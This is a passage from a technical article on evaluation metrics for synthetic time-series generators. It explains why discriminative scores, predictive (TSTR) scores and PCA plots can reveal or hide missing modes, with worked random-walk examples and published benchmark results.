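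On simulated series in which each value stays close to the previous one, one generator scored 0.11 with the signature classifier, 0.32 with the GRU and 0.47 with the random network. The score of 0.11 is about as good as TimeGAN's on Stocks, but 0.47 means that the random network could separate the generator's output from real data almost perfectly. Mueller and colleagues had trained this generator to match the average signature features of the real data, which probably explains why a classifier restricted to those features found so little difference.

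Each accuracy gives a lower bound on the same TV, so the highest one is the most informative. Here it implies a TV of at least about 0.94. But no classifier was always the strongest. On the daily returns of four stocks from one sector, another generator scored an almost perfect 0.0085 with the random network but 0.091 with the GRU.

If accuracy on held-out data exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling error can explain, the distributions differ. Accuracy near 0.5 shows only that this classifier found no difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about GANs, where a small distance can mean either that Q is close to P or that the available discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

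Papers often treat a low score as stronger evidence than this. *Closing the Loop* uses the discriminative score as its main metric because the score directly probes the gap between the real and generated distributions, and it interprets a score of 0 as meaning that generated data are indistinguishable from real data. It also warns that a model can pass this test while corrupting the dependence between consecutive steps. The warning is sensible for a weak classifier, but it contradicts the paper's interpretation of a score of 0, because a perfect classifier that sees the whole window would detect the corruption.

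### Full coverage with the worst possible score

The score can also be poor for a generator that covers all the data. Suppose another generator for the random-walk data produces both groups in the right proportions, with the right starting levels and steps, but a programming error sets the last of the 24 values in each window to 0. Real windows stay near 0.3 or 0.7, so they almost never end at 0. A classifier can separate real from generated windows perfectly using only the last value, so the score is 0.5, the worst possible.

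The generator that misses a fifth of the data scores 0.10, so the discriminative score ranks it far ahead of the second generator. Yet deleting the last time step from all windows, real and generated, would make the second generator perfect, while nothing in the first generator's output could replace the missing group. None of the second generator's windows could be a real one, so its TV is 1 and, in the strict mathematical sense, it has no coverage. That doesn't help someone who wants to know whether all the groups are present.

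Subtler artefacts can have the same effect on TV. If the real values are rounded to two decimals and the generated ones are not, the two sets hardly overlap, and a perfect classifier would separate them almost without error. A small recurrent network would probably not detect the rounding. So whether an artefact ruins the score depends on how easily the classifier can detect it, not on how much it matters to the user.

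Poinsignon and colleagues' results on recordings of brain activity show that two measures of similarity can differ widely. SigDiffusion, a generative model, has an average discriminative score of 0.400, while another, FourierDiffusion, has 0.011. Their scores are close on Context-FID, which compares real and generated data in the representation learned by a separate network, at 0.020 and 0.015. The classifier may have found a minor artefact in SigDiffusion's output, or Context-FID may have missed a serious fault. It would be useful to check which time steps and features the classifier relies on, because the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

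## What does a good predictive score show, and why can it hide missing data?

The evaluator tests the forecaster on all the real windows, including those from groups that the generator never produces. Even so, the predictive score often fails to reveal missing data, because a forecaster can do well on a group that was absent from its training data, and because a small group has little weight in the average.

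### Forecasting tests what comes next

The probability of a whole series is the probability of its first value, times the probability of the second value given the first, and so on:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Yoon and colleagues use this product to give TimeGAN two objectives, matching the distribution of whole series and matching the conditional distribution of each value given the earlier ones. The predictive score concerns only the conditional distributions. *TIMED* likewise interprets it as a measure of how well the generated data preserve dependencies over time.

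In the random-walk example, the generator's only fault is in P(x₁), because it never starts a window near 0.3. The forecaster never predicts the first value of a window, so the score doesn't directly depend on how often each starting level occurs.

The forecaster also doesn't need to learn the whole conditional distribution. Zhang's code trains it to minimise the absolute error, and the median of the possible next values minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose a generator produced only flat lines, at levels spread between 0.2 and 0.8. Its windows would contain no random steps, so a good classifier could recognise them almost perfectly. But a forecaster trained on them could learn that the next value equals the current one. That is also the best forecast for the real data, so the score would be 0.008, the best achievable.

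Rare events hardly affect the median either. De Marco, Pham and Zanni (2026), in *Schrödinger bridges with jumps for time series generation*, simulated a process that makes small random moves and occasionally jumps back towards its starting level. With their settings, about one step in 25 contains a jump, and the average jump is about six times the size of an ordinary move. They also tested a generator without jumps, which could not reproduce the large moves. The ideal forecast for this process leans slightly towards the starting level, because a jump would go that way. A forecaster trained on data from a generator that got everything right except the jumps would miss this lean, but its mean absolute error would be only about 0.1% higher.

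### Covered and missing data

Suppose the generator reproduces a share c of the real data and misses the rest. For any trained forecaster, the average error on all the real windows is

predictive score = c × (error on covered data) + (1 − c) × (error on missing data).

If the generator reproduces the covered part perfectly, the forecaster's error on that part should be about as low as it would be with real training data. The missing group can then raise the score only through the second term, and only if the forecaster does worse on that group than one trained on real data would.

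In the random-walk example, the best forecast in both groups is that the next value equals the current one. A forecaster that learns this rule from the high windows has an error of about 0.008 on the low windows too, so the score is about 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.008 = 0.008. The score would be the same if the generator also produced the low group.

The score does get worse if the missing group behaves differently. Suppose the low windows climbed by an average of 0.015 per step, on top of the same random steps. They would start near 0.3 and end near 0.65, which no high window does. A forecaster trained on real data could learn the climb and would still have an error of about 0.008. One trained only on high windows would keep predicting the current value, and its error on the low windows would roughly double to 0.016. The score would be 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.0096, an increase of only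 20%, even though the missing fifth of the data has a completely different shape.

More generally, if both groups are equally predictable and the error on the missing data is k times what it could be, the score rises by a fraction (1 − c)(k − 1):

| Share of the data missing | Error on the missing data | Increase in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | unchanged | 0% |
| 20% | doubled | 20% |
| 5% | doubled | 5% |
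| 1% | doubled | 1% |
| 1% | ten times as large | 9% |

Unlike an ideal discriminative score, the predictive score puts no limit on how much of the data can be missing, even with an ideal forecaster. A generator that produced only the low group would miss 80% of the data. Its ideal discriminative score would be 0.40, which is poor, but its predictive score could still be 0.008.

### When a forecaster fails to extrapolate

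All this assumes the forecaster applies "next equals current" at every level. A neural network trained on the high group is trained only on values between about 0.55 and 0.85, so its training doesn't determine what it predicts at 0.3.

The forecaster in Zhang's code is a GRU that passes its hidden values through the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. Such a network can closely follow a straight line within the range of its training data but bend away from it outside that range. If its forecasts were off by 0.02 for low windows, the score would be about 0.010 instead of 0.008. If the forecasts never fell below 0.55, the error on low windows would be about 0.25 and the score about 0.056, which is seven times the best achievable score and would make the missing group obvious.

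A different forecaster might predict the change from the current value instead of the next value. The changes have the same distribution in both groups, so this forecaster would be as accurate on low windows as on the others, and its score would be 0.008. The same generated data could receive a score of 0.008 or 0.056, depending on the design of the forecaster. A forecaster that generalises better makes the missing group harder to detect, whereas a better classifier, used for the discriminative score, finds more of the difference between real and generated data.

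If the evaluator subtracts each window's mean before training, the high and low windows in this example become indistinguishable, and no forecaster could reveal that one group is missing. Extrapolation is most likely to fail when the missing series take values far from any in the generated data and the evaluator has left those values unchanged.

### TimeGAN's results on Stocks

The results that Yoon and colleagues published in 2019 show how little the predictive score can vary between very different generators. These are their scores on Stocks:

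| Training data for the forecaster | Predictive score | Discriminative score |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.036 | – |
| TimeGAN | 0.038 | 0.102 |
| T-Forcing | 0.038 | 0.226 |
| C-RNN-GAN | 0.038 | 0.399 |
| RCGAN | 0.040 | 0.196 |
| WaveGAN | 0.041 | 0.217 |
| WaveNet | 0.042 | 0.232 |
| P-Forcing | 0.043 | 0.257 |

TimeGAN, T-Forcing and C-RNN-GAN share the best predictive score on Stocks. T-Forcing is a recurrent network that learns to predict each step from the real steps before it, and C-RNN-GAN is an earlier GAN built from recurrent networks. Yoon and colleagues call it remarkable that TimeGAN's predictive scores are almost as good as those of the original data. C-RNN-GAN's predictive score on Stocks is also almost as good as the original data's, even though its discriminative score is the worst of all the generators.

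A discriminative score of 0.399 means that the classifier was right about 90% of the time. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between C-RNN-GAN's distribution and the real one must then be at least about 0.8, so the two share at most about a fifth of their probability. C-RNN-GAN's output is therefore far from the real distribution, yet a forecaster trained on it does as well as one trained on TimeGAN's output. This is true whether or not C-RNN-GAN dropped any modes.

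TimeGAN's score is about 6% above the baseline. Missing data would explain that gap if the model missed 6% of the data and the error on that part doubled, or if it missed 20% and the error there rose by 28%. Ordinary imperfections in the generated prices could also explain it. The reported margin of error on each score is 0.001, which is half the gap.

The two scores can rank generators in opposite order. Yoon and colleagues also simulated series in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise. In the setting with the strongest correlations, P-Forcing, an adversarial variant of T-Forcing, had a better predictive score than C-RNN-GAN (0.289 against 0.299) but a much worse discriminative score (0.396 against 0.220).

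The predictive score separates generators better on other data. On the medical event sequences, the seven generators score from 0.303 to 0.360, against a baseline of 0.293, and TimeGAN is the best on both scores.

Predictive scores differ less among newer generators. *TimeMAR* (Xu, Zhong and Hu, 2026) lists them for eight generators. On the simulated sine waves, seven score 0.093, against a baseline of 0.094, although their discriminative scores range from 0.003 to 0.041. On Energy, where the forecaster's target is probably random noise, DiffWave has a nearly ideal predictive score of 0.251, although the classifier recognised its output almost without error (a discriminative score of 0.493).

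Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive score has "limited discriminative power" in some cases. They report this score in an appendix and base their main analysis on the discriminative score and Context-FID. Their figures for TimeGAN and the baselines on these datasets match those in the 2019 paper to the last digit, so they probably copied them. Small differences between the copied figures and the newer ones may therefore mean little.

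### Labelled tasks can expose missing classes

The predictive score is a form of TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real), and *GenTS* uses the two names interchangeably. TSTR can detect missing modes, but the argument for this was originally about classification.

Yoon and colleagues drew on *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017), which trains a classifier on labelled generated series and tests it on real ones. Suppose every window in the random-walk example had the label "high" or "low". A classifier trained on the generated data would see no examples of "low", so it would label every window "high". It would label about 80% of the real windows correctly, while a classifier trained on real data would label nearly all of them correctly. The drop of about 20 percentage points matches the share of real windows that the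 generated data leaves out.

The same decomposition applies to both tasks, but they have very different errors on the missing data. A classifier gets every low window wrong because it can't assign a label that was absent from its training data, while a forecaster can get low windows right because the high ones follow the same rule. TSTR therefore reveals a missing group when the correct answers for that group can't be learned from the other groups.

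The reverse procedure, TRTS, would not reveal the missing group. A classifier trained on real data would correctly label every generated window "high" and reach 100% accuracy, because the generated test set contains no windows from the missing group. Hyland and colleagues preferred TSTR because mode collapse would not lower the TRTS score.

Koochali, Walch and colleagues (2022) describe the same asymmetry in *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain*. They add that TSTR can detect partial coverage but not extra samples that resemble nothing in the real data, since a classifier may learn to handle these without getting worse at real ones. Their experiments with removed classes mostly agree with this account. They also write that neither TSTR nor TRTS can reflect diversity, which seems to contradict the claim that TSTR can detect partial coverage. Both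 statements can be right if the first is about variety within a class and the second is about whole classes, because a classifier may label a class correctly without having seen every kind of series in it.

TSTR can also fail to detect that a generator produces a class too rarely. If the generator produced low windows 1% of the time instead of 20%, a set of 1,000 generated windows would contain about ten of them. Ten examples may well be enough for a classifier to learn the difference between 0.3 and 0.7, and its accuracy would then be close to 100%.

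Hyland and colleagues' experiments could not reveal a missing class, because the researchers took the labels for the generated data from the real data. Every class therefore had the right number of samples, and only the quality and variety within each class could go wrong. In one experiment, they generated the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 as time series. A classifier trained on real digits had an accuracy of 99.1% on real digits and 98.8% on generated ones (TRTS), a difference within the margin of error. A classifier trained on generated digits had an accuracy of only 97.5% on real ones (TSTR). Slightly reduced variety would produce this pattern, but so could other faults.

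They also generated four vital signs of intensive care patients, using data from 17,693 patients. They trained a classifier on either real or generated data to predict from the first four hours whether each vital sign would cross a critical threshold in the next hour. They measured its average precision. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who cross the threshold. For low blood pressure, which affected 39% of patients, average precision fell from 0.97 with real data to 0.82 with generated data. For high blood pressure, which affected 5%, it fell from 0.86 to 0.42. The generator may have reproduced the rare cases less well, but average precision also drops more easily when there are few true cases.

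### An example from images

The best-known large test of this kind used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the generated images and tested it on real ones. They called the classifier's accuracy the *classification accuracy score*.

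When the classifier was trained on real images, its first choice was right for 73.09% of the test images, and the right class was among its top five choices for 91.47%. When it was trained on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, these figures fell to 42.65% and 65.92%, relative declines of 41.6% and 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps the two declines. Images from VQ-VAE-2, a likelihood-based model, gave better results, with 54.83% and 77.59%.

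The usual image measures ranked the two models in the opposite order. FID, for example, compares the features a trained network extracts from real and generated images, and a lower score is better. BigGAN-deep scored 11.78 and VQ-VAE-2 scored 38.05.

Ravuri and Vinyals also varied diversity directly, using BigGAN-deep's truncation setting, which limits how extreme the generator's random inputs can be. Lower truncation values produce better-looking but less varied images. Ravuri and Vinyals compared how truncation affected accuracy and the Inception Score, which rises when a trained classifier can confidently assign images to a class, but does not fall when images within a class lack variety.

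| Training images | Inception Score (higher is better) | Accuracy on real images (first choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation 0.2 | 339 | 5.1% |
| Truncation 0.5 | 316 | 15.7% |
| Truncation 1.0 | 215 | 39.1% |
| Truncation 1.5 | 109 | 42.7% |
| Truncation 2.0 | 50 | 41.0% |
| Real images | 332 | 73.1% |

The least varied images had a better Inception Score than real photographs, but the classifier trained on them was almost useless. TSTR can therefore detect missing variety within classes if the task is hard enough to require varied examples, such as recognising an object in any position and setting. A model can learn to predict the next value of a random walk without that variety.

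A poor predictive score shows that a generator has failed to capture something, but a good score doesn't show that it has captured everything. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that merely memorised the training set would score as well as the real data. A generator that mixed perfect images with pure noise could also score that well, because the noise need not affect how the classifier labels real images. Accuracy, like the discriminative score, also doesn't distinguish an output of 0.51 from an output of 1.

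### Useful for one task, on average

A good predictive score shows that the generated data are useful for a particular forecasting task, with a particular forecaster, on average over the real data. Yoon and colleagues introduced the score as a measure of usefulness and claimed no more than this.

The same generated data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, some of the least varied images improved top-five accuracy by about 0.2%. The more varied images, which had worked best as a replacement, lowered accuracy.

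Hyland and colleagues found something similar when they trained their generator with added noise to protect patients' privacy. The generated vital signs became less realistic and more extreme, but the warnings for low oxygen were nearly as good as before. Their score fell from 0.88 to 0.86, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that the more extreme values did little harm because the task was to predict extreme values. On the handwritten digits, privacy protection reduced accuracy from 97.5% to about 75%.

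An average can also hide a complete failure on a small group. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images got every real balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula wrong. Four classes out of 1,000 can change the overall accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and Ravuri and Vinyals found the problem only by calculating accuracy for each class. An evaluator can also calculate forecasting error for each group if the real series have group labels, but this will reveal a missing group only if the forecaster does worse on it.

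## What happens to the scores when part of the data is removed on purpose?

Several research groups have tested these scores without using a generative model. They remove part of a set of real or simulated series and score the rest as if a model had produced it. They know exactly what is missing, and the quality of the remaining series is unchanged.

### Two groups in changing proportions

Abbahaddou and Aboussalah proposed DMD-GEN, a measure that compares the dominant dynamic patterns of real and generated series. To test it against the two standard scores, they simulated sets of 1,000 series, each with 129 time steps and 65 features, which are readings at neighbouring positions. Each series is a pattern that oscillates along these positions. The pattern is a single hump left of centre in one group, and two lobes of opposite sign around the centre in the other.

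The "real" set is split equally between the two groups, while the "generated" set contains them in some other ratio. Each result is the percentage change in a score from its value when both sets are split 50:50.

The groups differ so much that they do not overlap. If one group makes up a share λ of the generated set, the total variation distance is therefore |0.5 − λ|, and the ideal discriminative score is half of that. The table compares this ideal score with the published changes and also includes Context-FID, the distance in a learned representation. Lower is better for all three measures.

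| Share of one group (λ) | Ideal discriminative score | Change in discriminative score | Change in predictive score | Change in Context-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | +587% | −0.54% | +36,796% |
| 20% | 0.15 | +443% | −0.71% | +18,395% |
| 30% | 0.10 | +181% | −0.83% | +8,210% |
| 40% | 0.05 | −21% | −0.40% | +1,875% |
| 60% | 0.05 | −17% | +0.35% | +1,856% |
| 70% | 0.10 | +143% | +0.54% | +7,020% |

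The predictive score hardly changes. It even improves slightly at every share below 50%, including the most lopsided mix. It seems to depend more on which group is more common than on how far the mix is from 50:50, though changes this small could be noise.

The forecaster's target may be part of the reason. In the commonly used code, the forecaster predicts only the last feature. If Abbahaddou and Aboussalah used that code and kept the positions in order, the target was the reading at the right edge, where the amplitude of each group's pattern is less than 3% of its peak.

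The test also never removes a group completely. At a share of 10%, the generated set still has about 100 series from the rarer group, each with 128 next steps to learn from, which may be enough to train a forecaster. Because the two groups follow different patterns, removing one entirely might have raised the predictive score a great deal. The experiment shows only that the score can fail to reflect a severe shortage of one group.

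### Why did the discriminative score fall at 40%?

The discriminative score reacts strongly to large shifts in the mix, but it is lower at 40% and 60% than at the correct 50%. Taken literally, this would mean that the two wrong mixes resemble the real data more closely than the right one.

The scores behind these percentages are small. Abbahaddou and Aboussalah don't give the absolute values, but the ideal scores set upper limits on them. At a share of 20%, the score was 5.43 times the baseline and, apart from sampling error, can't have exceeded 0.15, so the baseline was at most about 0.028. At a share of 40%, the score was 21% below the baseline, so it was at most about 0.022, less than half the ideal 0.05.

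Chance alone can produce scores of this size. With a fifth of the data (400 series) held out for testing, as in *GenTS*, even a perfect generator would score about 0.02 on average. The scores at 40%, 50% and 60% are probably all noise.

A shift to 40% is as hard to detect as the removal of 10% of the data, so even a perfect classifier would have had only a 64% chance of detecting it. The ideal outputs are also close to the 0.5 threshold, at 0.56 for a series from the rarer group and 0.45 for one from the more common group. At a share of 10%, they are 0.83 and 0.36, so the classifier's outputs can be off by much more and still fall on the correct side of the threshold.

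Percentage increases are unstable when the baseline is near zero, because a small chance difference in the baseline can change them greatly. For example, a score of 0.05 would be a 400% increase over a baseline of 0.01, but a 100% increase over a baseline of 0.025. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

Context-FID's baseline is also close to zero, so its increase of 36,796% doesn't make it 60 times as sensitive as the discriminative score. Its steady rise as the mix moves away from 50:50 is more convincing, as are its nearly equal results at 40% and 60%. DMD-GEN shows the same pattern, rising by 115% at both 40% and 60%, by 312% at 30% and by 314% at 70%. Noise would be unlikely to produce such matching pairs. Still, Abbahaddou and Aboussalah designed both DMD-GEN and the test, and the test uses two groups with clearly different dynamics, which a measure of dynamics is well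 suited to tell apart.

A permutation test would avoid dividing by an unstable baseline. Stone (2026), in *PTED*, points out that it works with any statistic computed from two samples. The evaluator pools the real and generated series, assigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and computes the score again. Repeating this N times shows how large the score gets when there is no difference to find. The p-value is

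p = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the original)/(N + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. For the discriminative score, each shuffle requires training a new classifier, which is slow but feasible because the classifier is usually small.

### A benchmark of 41 measures

*STEB* (Stenger, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested far more measures on more varied data. The benchmark alters real time series in 13 ways, such as adding noise, smoothing the series or shifting the features against each other. It applies each change at 11 strengths from 0 to 1 and records how each measure's score changes. The main experiment covers 41 measures and ten datasets and repeats every test with ten random seeds.

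One of the 13 changes is mode dropping. At a strength of 0.4, it replaces all the series in 40% of the classes with series from the remaining classes. Another change gradually replaces the smallest class, to test sensitivity to rare events. A third reduces variety within each class by replacing series with noisy duplicates of others.

The main result for each measure is a *reliability indicator* between 0 and 1. If a change should make the score worse, the benchmark compares all 55 pairs of the 11 scores, and the indicator is the share of pairs in which the stronger change has the worse score. A tie counts as a failure. For example, if there were only four strengths and the discriminative scores were 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, from the weakest change to the strongest, five of the six pairs would be in the right order and the indicator would be 0.83. If a change should have no effect, the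 indicator is roughly the share of scores within 5% of their median.

How a measure should respond to mode dropping depends on the quality it assesses. Stenger and colleagues expect a fidelity measure to stay the same, because the remaining series are as realistic as before, but they expect a measure of *representativeness* to get worse. They define representativeness as how plausible the generated set is as a sample from the real distribution, which includes its diversity and its usefulness for later tasks.

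These are some of the results for representativeness. Stenger and colleagues ranked 40 measures, because almost all the tests of the remaining one failed.

| Measure | Rank | Average reliability | Standard deviation across tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-precision | 1 | 0.746 | 0.314 |
| Coverage | 2 | 0.717 | 0.360 |
| Neural network classifier on embedded series | 4 | 0.703 | 0.236 |
| Context-FID | 9 | 0.678 | 0.406 |
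| Linear classifier on embedded series | 10 | 0.674 | 0.345 |
| Predictive score | 25 | 0.570 | 0.229 |
| Discriminative score | 33 | 0.379 | 0.252 |

*Coverage* here is the name of a particular measure, the share of real series that have a generated series close by.

In tests where scores should get worse, a measure that fluctuated at random would put about half the pairs in the right order, so an indicator of 0.5 means the measure is useless there. The predictive score's average of 0.570 is not much better. The discriminative score's average is below 0.5, which random fluctuation alone would not explain.

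Ties are probably the cause. In one test, STEB scales the data to between 0 and 1 and adds random noise. Even at the weakest setting above zero, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A good classifier might recognise every noisy series at that strength and above, with an accuracy of 1 each time. Only the 10 pairs that include the unaltered data would then count as correct, so the indicator would be 0.18. A classifier that learned nothing and gave every series the same label would have an accuracy of 0.5 throughout and an indicator of 0. The discriminative score can therefore do badly in this benchmark because its classifier is too weak or too good, and the average doesn't show which.

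### A better classifier on the same data

The fourth-ranked measure also trains a classifier to separate real from generated series, but its average reliability is 0.703, compared with 0.379 for the usual discriminative score. The idea behind that score can therefore work much better than the usual version does.

The usual score comes from a recurrent network trained on the raw series. The better score comes from an ordinary neural network trained on an embedding of each series, a vector of numbers produced by a separate network called TS2Vec. Three other classifiers trained on the same embeddings also did better than the usual score, with averages from 0.590 to 0.674.

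All four also replace accuracy with the *AUROC* (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real series a higher output than a randomly chosen generated one, with ties counting as half. In the random-walk example, an ideal classifier outputs 1 for the missing 20% of windows and 0.44 for the rest. The AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, the same as the best possible accuracy.

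If training stops early and an output changes from 0.44 to 0.51, accuracy falls to 0.5, but the AUROC stays at 0.60 because it depends only on the order of the outputs. The AUROC can also take many more values than accuracy, so ties are less common. STEB doesn't separate the effect of the AUROC from those of the embedding and the classifier, so some of the improvement may not come from the classifier.

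### How much does the ranking reveal about missing modes?

Mode dropping has little weight in the ranking's averages, which cover all the changes, because it requires class labels and only five of the ten datasets have them. With ten seeds, that makes 50 of about 1,020 tests for each measure, so failing all 50 instead of passing them would change a measure's average by only about 0.05. Replacing the smallest class accounts for another 50 tests, so the ranking mostly reflects sensitivity to noise and distortion.

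The results for α-precision support this reading. This measure checks whether generated series fall in the typical region of the real data, and it ranks first for both fidelity and representativeness. Stenger and colleagues expect a good fidelity measure to ignore mode dropping and a good representativeness measure to react to it, so the same measure could hardly lead both rankings if mode dropping had much weight in them.

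The results also vary widely from test to test, as the standard deviations show. Stenger and colleagues warn that measures close together in the ranking can't be put in a definite order. The gap between 0.379 and 0.703 is large for averages over about 1,000 tests, but it doesn't predict which classifier would do better on a particular dataset with a particular group missing. Stenger and colleagues also say their changes aren't meant to imitate the output of real generators.

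The indicator is also limited because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how much they differ. A score that rose from 0.2500 to 0.2510 in perfect order would have an indicator of 1, but the change would be too small to notice in practice. Räisä and colleagues set a stricter condition when they test fidelity and diversity measures on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic samples. To pass, a diversity measure must fall by at least 0.1 as modes disappear, and a fidelity measure must stay level.

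STEB's altered sets also consist largely of copies of real series. At a strength of 0, the "generated" set is the real set in a different order. Each series then appears under both labels, so a classifier that memorises its training examples will tend to mislabel their copies in the test set. An actual generative model would rarely cause this problem.

In their controlled experiments, Simionescu and Costa (*Beyond Realism*, 2026) draw the real and "generated" samples separately from the same known distribution, then damage only the generated ones. Two of their four measures closely resemble the usual scores. One divides the performance of a classifier trained on generated data by that of a classifier trained on real data. The other equals 1 minus twice the discriminative score, apart from minor differences in how accuracy is computed.

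One experiment replaced more and more of the generated samples with copies of the training data. Real and generated samples became more mixed, which would normally be a good sign. But the generated set added less to the real training data, because copies contain nothing new. Performance when training on generated data alone declined less consistently, which fits Ravuri and Vinyals's point about memorised training data.

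### Removing whole classes

Koochali and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on labelled data. They removed classes from 80 datasets in the UCR archive, a public collection of time series for classification, choosing datasets on which InceptionTime, a convolutional network, reached at least 80% accuracy. Each dataset's test set stood in for generated data. They compared TSTR with TRTS, using InceptionTime as the classifier for both.

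They removed classes in three ways:

- **One class at a time.** TRTS did not change on most datasets. TSTR fell on most of them, and it fell further when there were fewer classes.
- **One class after another.** TSTR fell roughly in a straight line as more classes disappeared, while TRTS stayed flat.
- **All classes but one.** TSTR fell on every dataset, but TRTS still failed to detect the loss.

Removing whole classes is an easy test for TSTR. One would expect the straight line if a classifier got every series from a missing class wrong and the rest right, because with N equally common classes, each missing class would then lower accuracy by 1/N. Of the 80 datasets, 37 have only two classes, so no more than one can be removed, and the classifier is then left with a single label to predict.

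On a few datasets, TSTR improved after a class was removed. Koochali and colleagues explain that the remaining classes became easier to tell apart. The classifier got the missing class wrong, but its improvement on the others more than made up for this. A class that is small and easy to confuse with others can therefore disappear without lowering overall accuracy.

Koochali and colleagues also tested a distance similar to Context-FID, which compares the mean and covariance of features from the classifier. On most datasets it rose only slightly when one class was removed, and sharply only after most classes were gone. Context-FID, by contrast, changed a lot after a small shift between Abbahaddou and Aboussalah's two groups. Removing one class out of many may barely affect the overall mean and covariance, whereas those two groups made up the whole dataset and looked very different. Context-FID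 may therefore be less sensitive to such changes in data with dozens of modes.

### Removing groups that have no label of their own

Koochali and colleagues removed groups that the classifier had to predict. Herurkar, Ali and Dengel (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data*, also removed groups that had no label of their own. They used three datasets of network traffic, in which each row describes a connection and is labeled as normal or an attack. The classifier was a random forest, which predicts by majority vote over many decision trees.

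Some tests removed all the rows with one of the two labels. Others ranked the combinations of values by frequency, as a rough guide to types of traffic, and removed the most common ones. The most severe tests kept only the rarest combinations. The table shows how far TSTR accuracy fell from its baseline, which was 1.000 on all three datasets.

| Rows removed | UNSW-NB15 | TON-IoT | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
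| All rows with label 0 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.433 |
| All rows with label 1 | 0.681 | 0.763 | 0.567 |
| The five most common combinations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.310 |
| All but the rarest 10% of combinations | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.567 |

In each dataset, the figures for the two labels add up to 1, as they should if the classifier gives every row the only label it has seen and TSTR falls by exactly the missing share.

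TSTR accuracy did not change when the five most common combinations were removed from UNSW-NB15 and TON-IoT, because the remaining rows were enough for a classifier to learn the difference between normal traffic and attacks. On CICIDS-2017 the accuracy did fall, and keeping only the rarest combinations lowered it by exactly as much as removing label 1. Probably none of the remaining rows had that label, so a missing label would again explain the drop.

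TRTS did not change in any of the 36 tests in which Herurkar and colleagues removed rows. It did change under strong noise in another experiment. When they replaced all the rows with a single average row and assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell by 0.499 on CICIDS-2017 and by 0.082 on UNSW-NB15, but did not change on TON-IoT. Random labels would cause a fall of about one half, so the wrong labels probably lowered the score, not the loss of variety. By contrast, the new measure that Herurkar and colleagues propose, a distance between real and generated rows in the features of an autoencoder, got worse in all 36 tests.

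A baseline accuracy of 1.000 suggests that the classification task was very easy, perhaps because a few features are enough to predict the label. TSTR also stayed at 1.000 when Herurkar and colleagues added strong noise to every row, so a harder task might have revealed more of the missing groups. On TON-IoT, a classifier trained on only the rarest tenth of the combinations still labelled 99.8% of the real traffic correctly.

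## How do PCA and t-SNE plots show what is missing?

Unlike the researchers in the removal experiments, who knew which series they had taken out, someone evaluating an actual generator doesn't know what is missing, if anything. They usually look for gaps in a scatter plot, where each point is one real or generated series and similar series should lie close together. A group that the generator never produces should then appear as a patch of real points with no generated points among them.

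A window of 24 time steps contains at least 24 numbers, which must be reduced to two coordinates to plot the window as a point. PCA keeps the two directions in which the data vary most and ignores the rest, while t-SNE is designed to keep each series close to its nearest neighbours.

### PCA step by step

1. Turn each real series into a vector x. A window of 24 steps with one feature becomes a vector of 24 numbers.
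2. Compute the average vector μ and subtract it from every x, so that the data are centred on zero.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C. Its entry for steps s and t is the average of (xₛ − μₛ)(xₜ − μₜ) over all windows, which is large if windows that are above average at step s tend to be above average at step t too.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions v for which Cv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component v₁, and the next is v₂.
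5. Plot each series at the coordinates v₁·(x − μ) and v₂·(x − μ), using the same μ, v₁ and v₂ for the generated series.
6. Report the *explained variance*, (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The explained variance is the share of the total variation that a PCA plot shows. A plot at 99% shows nearly all of it, but one at 20% leaves out most of the differences between series, and a missing group could differ from the others only in the directions left out.

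### The missing group in a PCA plot

In the random-walk example, suppose for simplicity that 80% of the real windows start at exactly 0.7 and 20% at exactly 0.3. The average window is then flat at 0.62. A high window is above this average at practically every step and a low window is below it, so the difference between the groups adds the same amount to every entry of C:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.0256.

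The random steps add at most 0.0023 to any entry of C, so its entries are almost equal. The entries of its leading eigenvector are therefore almost equal too, at about 1/√24 each. This makes a window's first coordinate roughly √24 times the difference between its average level and 0.62. High windows land around 0.39 and low ones around −1.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 in each group. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so some software would draw the mirror image.

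The first component explains about 98.5% of the variance. The second explains about 0.9% and mostly measures whether a window rises or falls.

In a plot of 1,000 real windows in red and 1,000 generated ones in blue, about 800 red points and all the blue points form one cloud around 0.39. The other 200 red points form a second cloud around −1.57, with no blue points nearby. The missing group is easy to see in this plot, even though it left the predictive score at its best achievable value and gave an ideal discriminative score of only 0.10.

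### Real data alone, or both sets?

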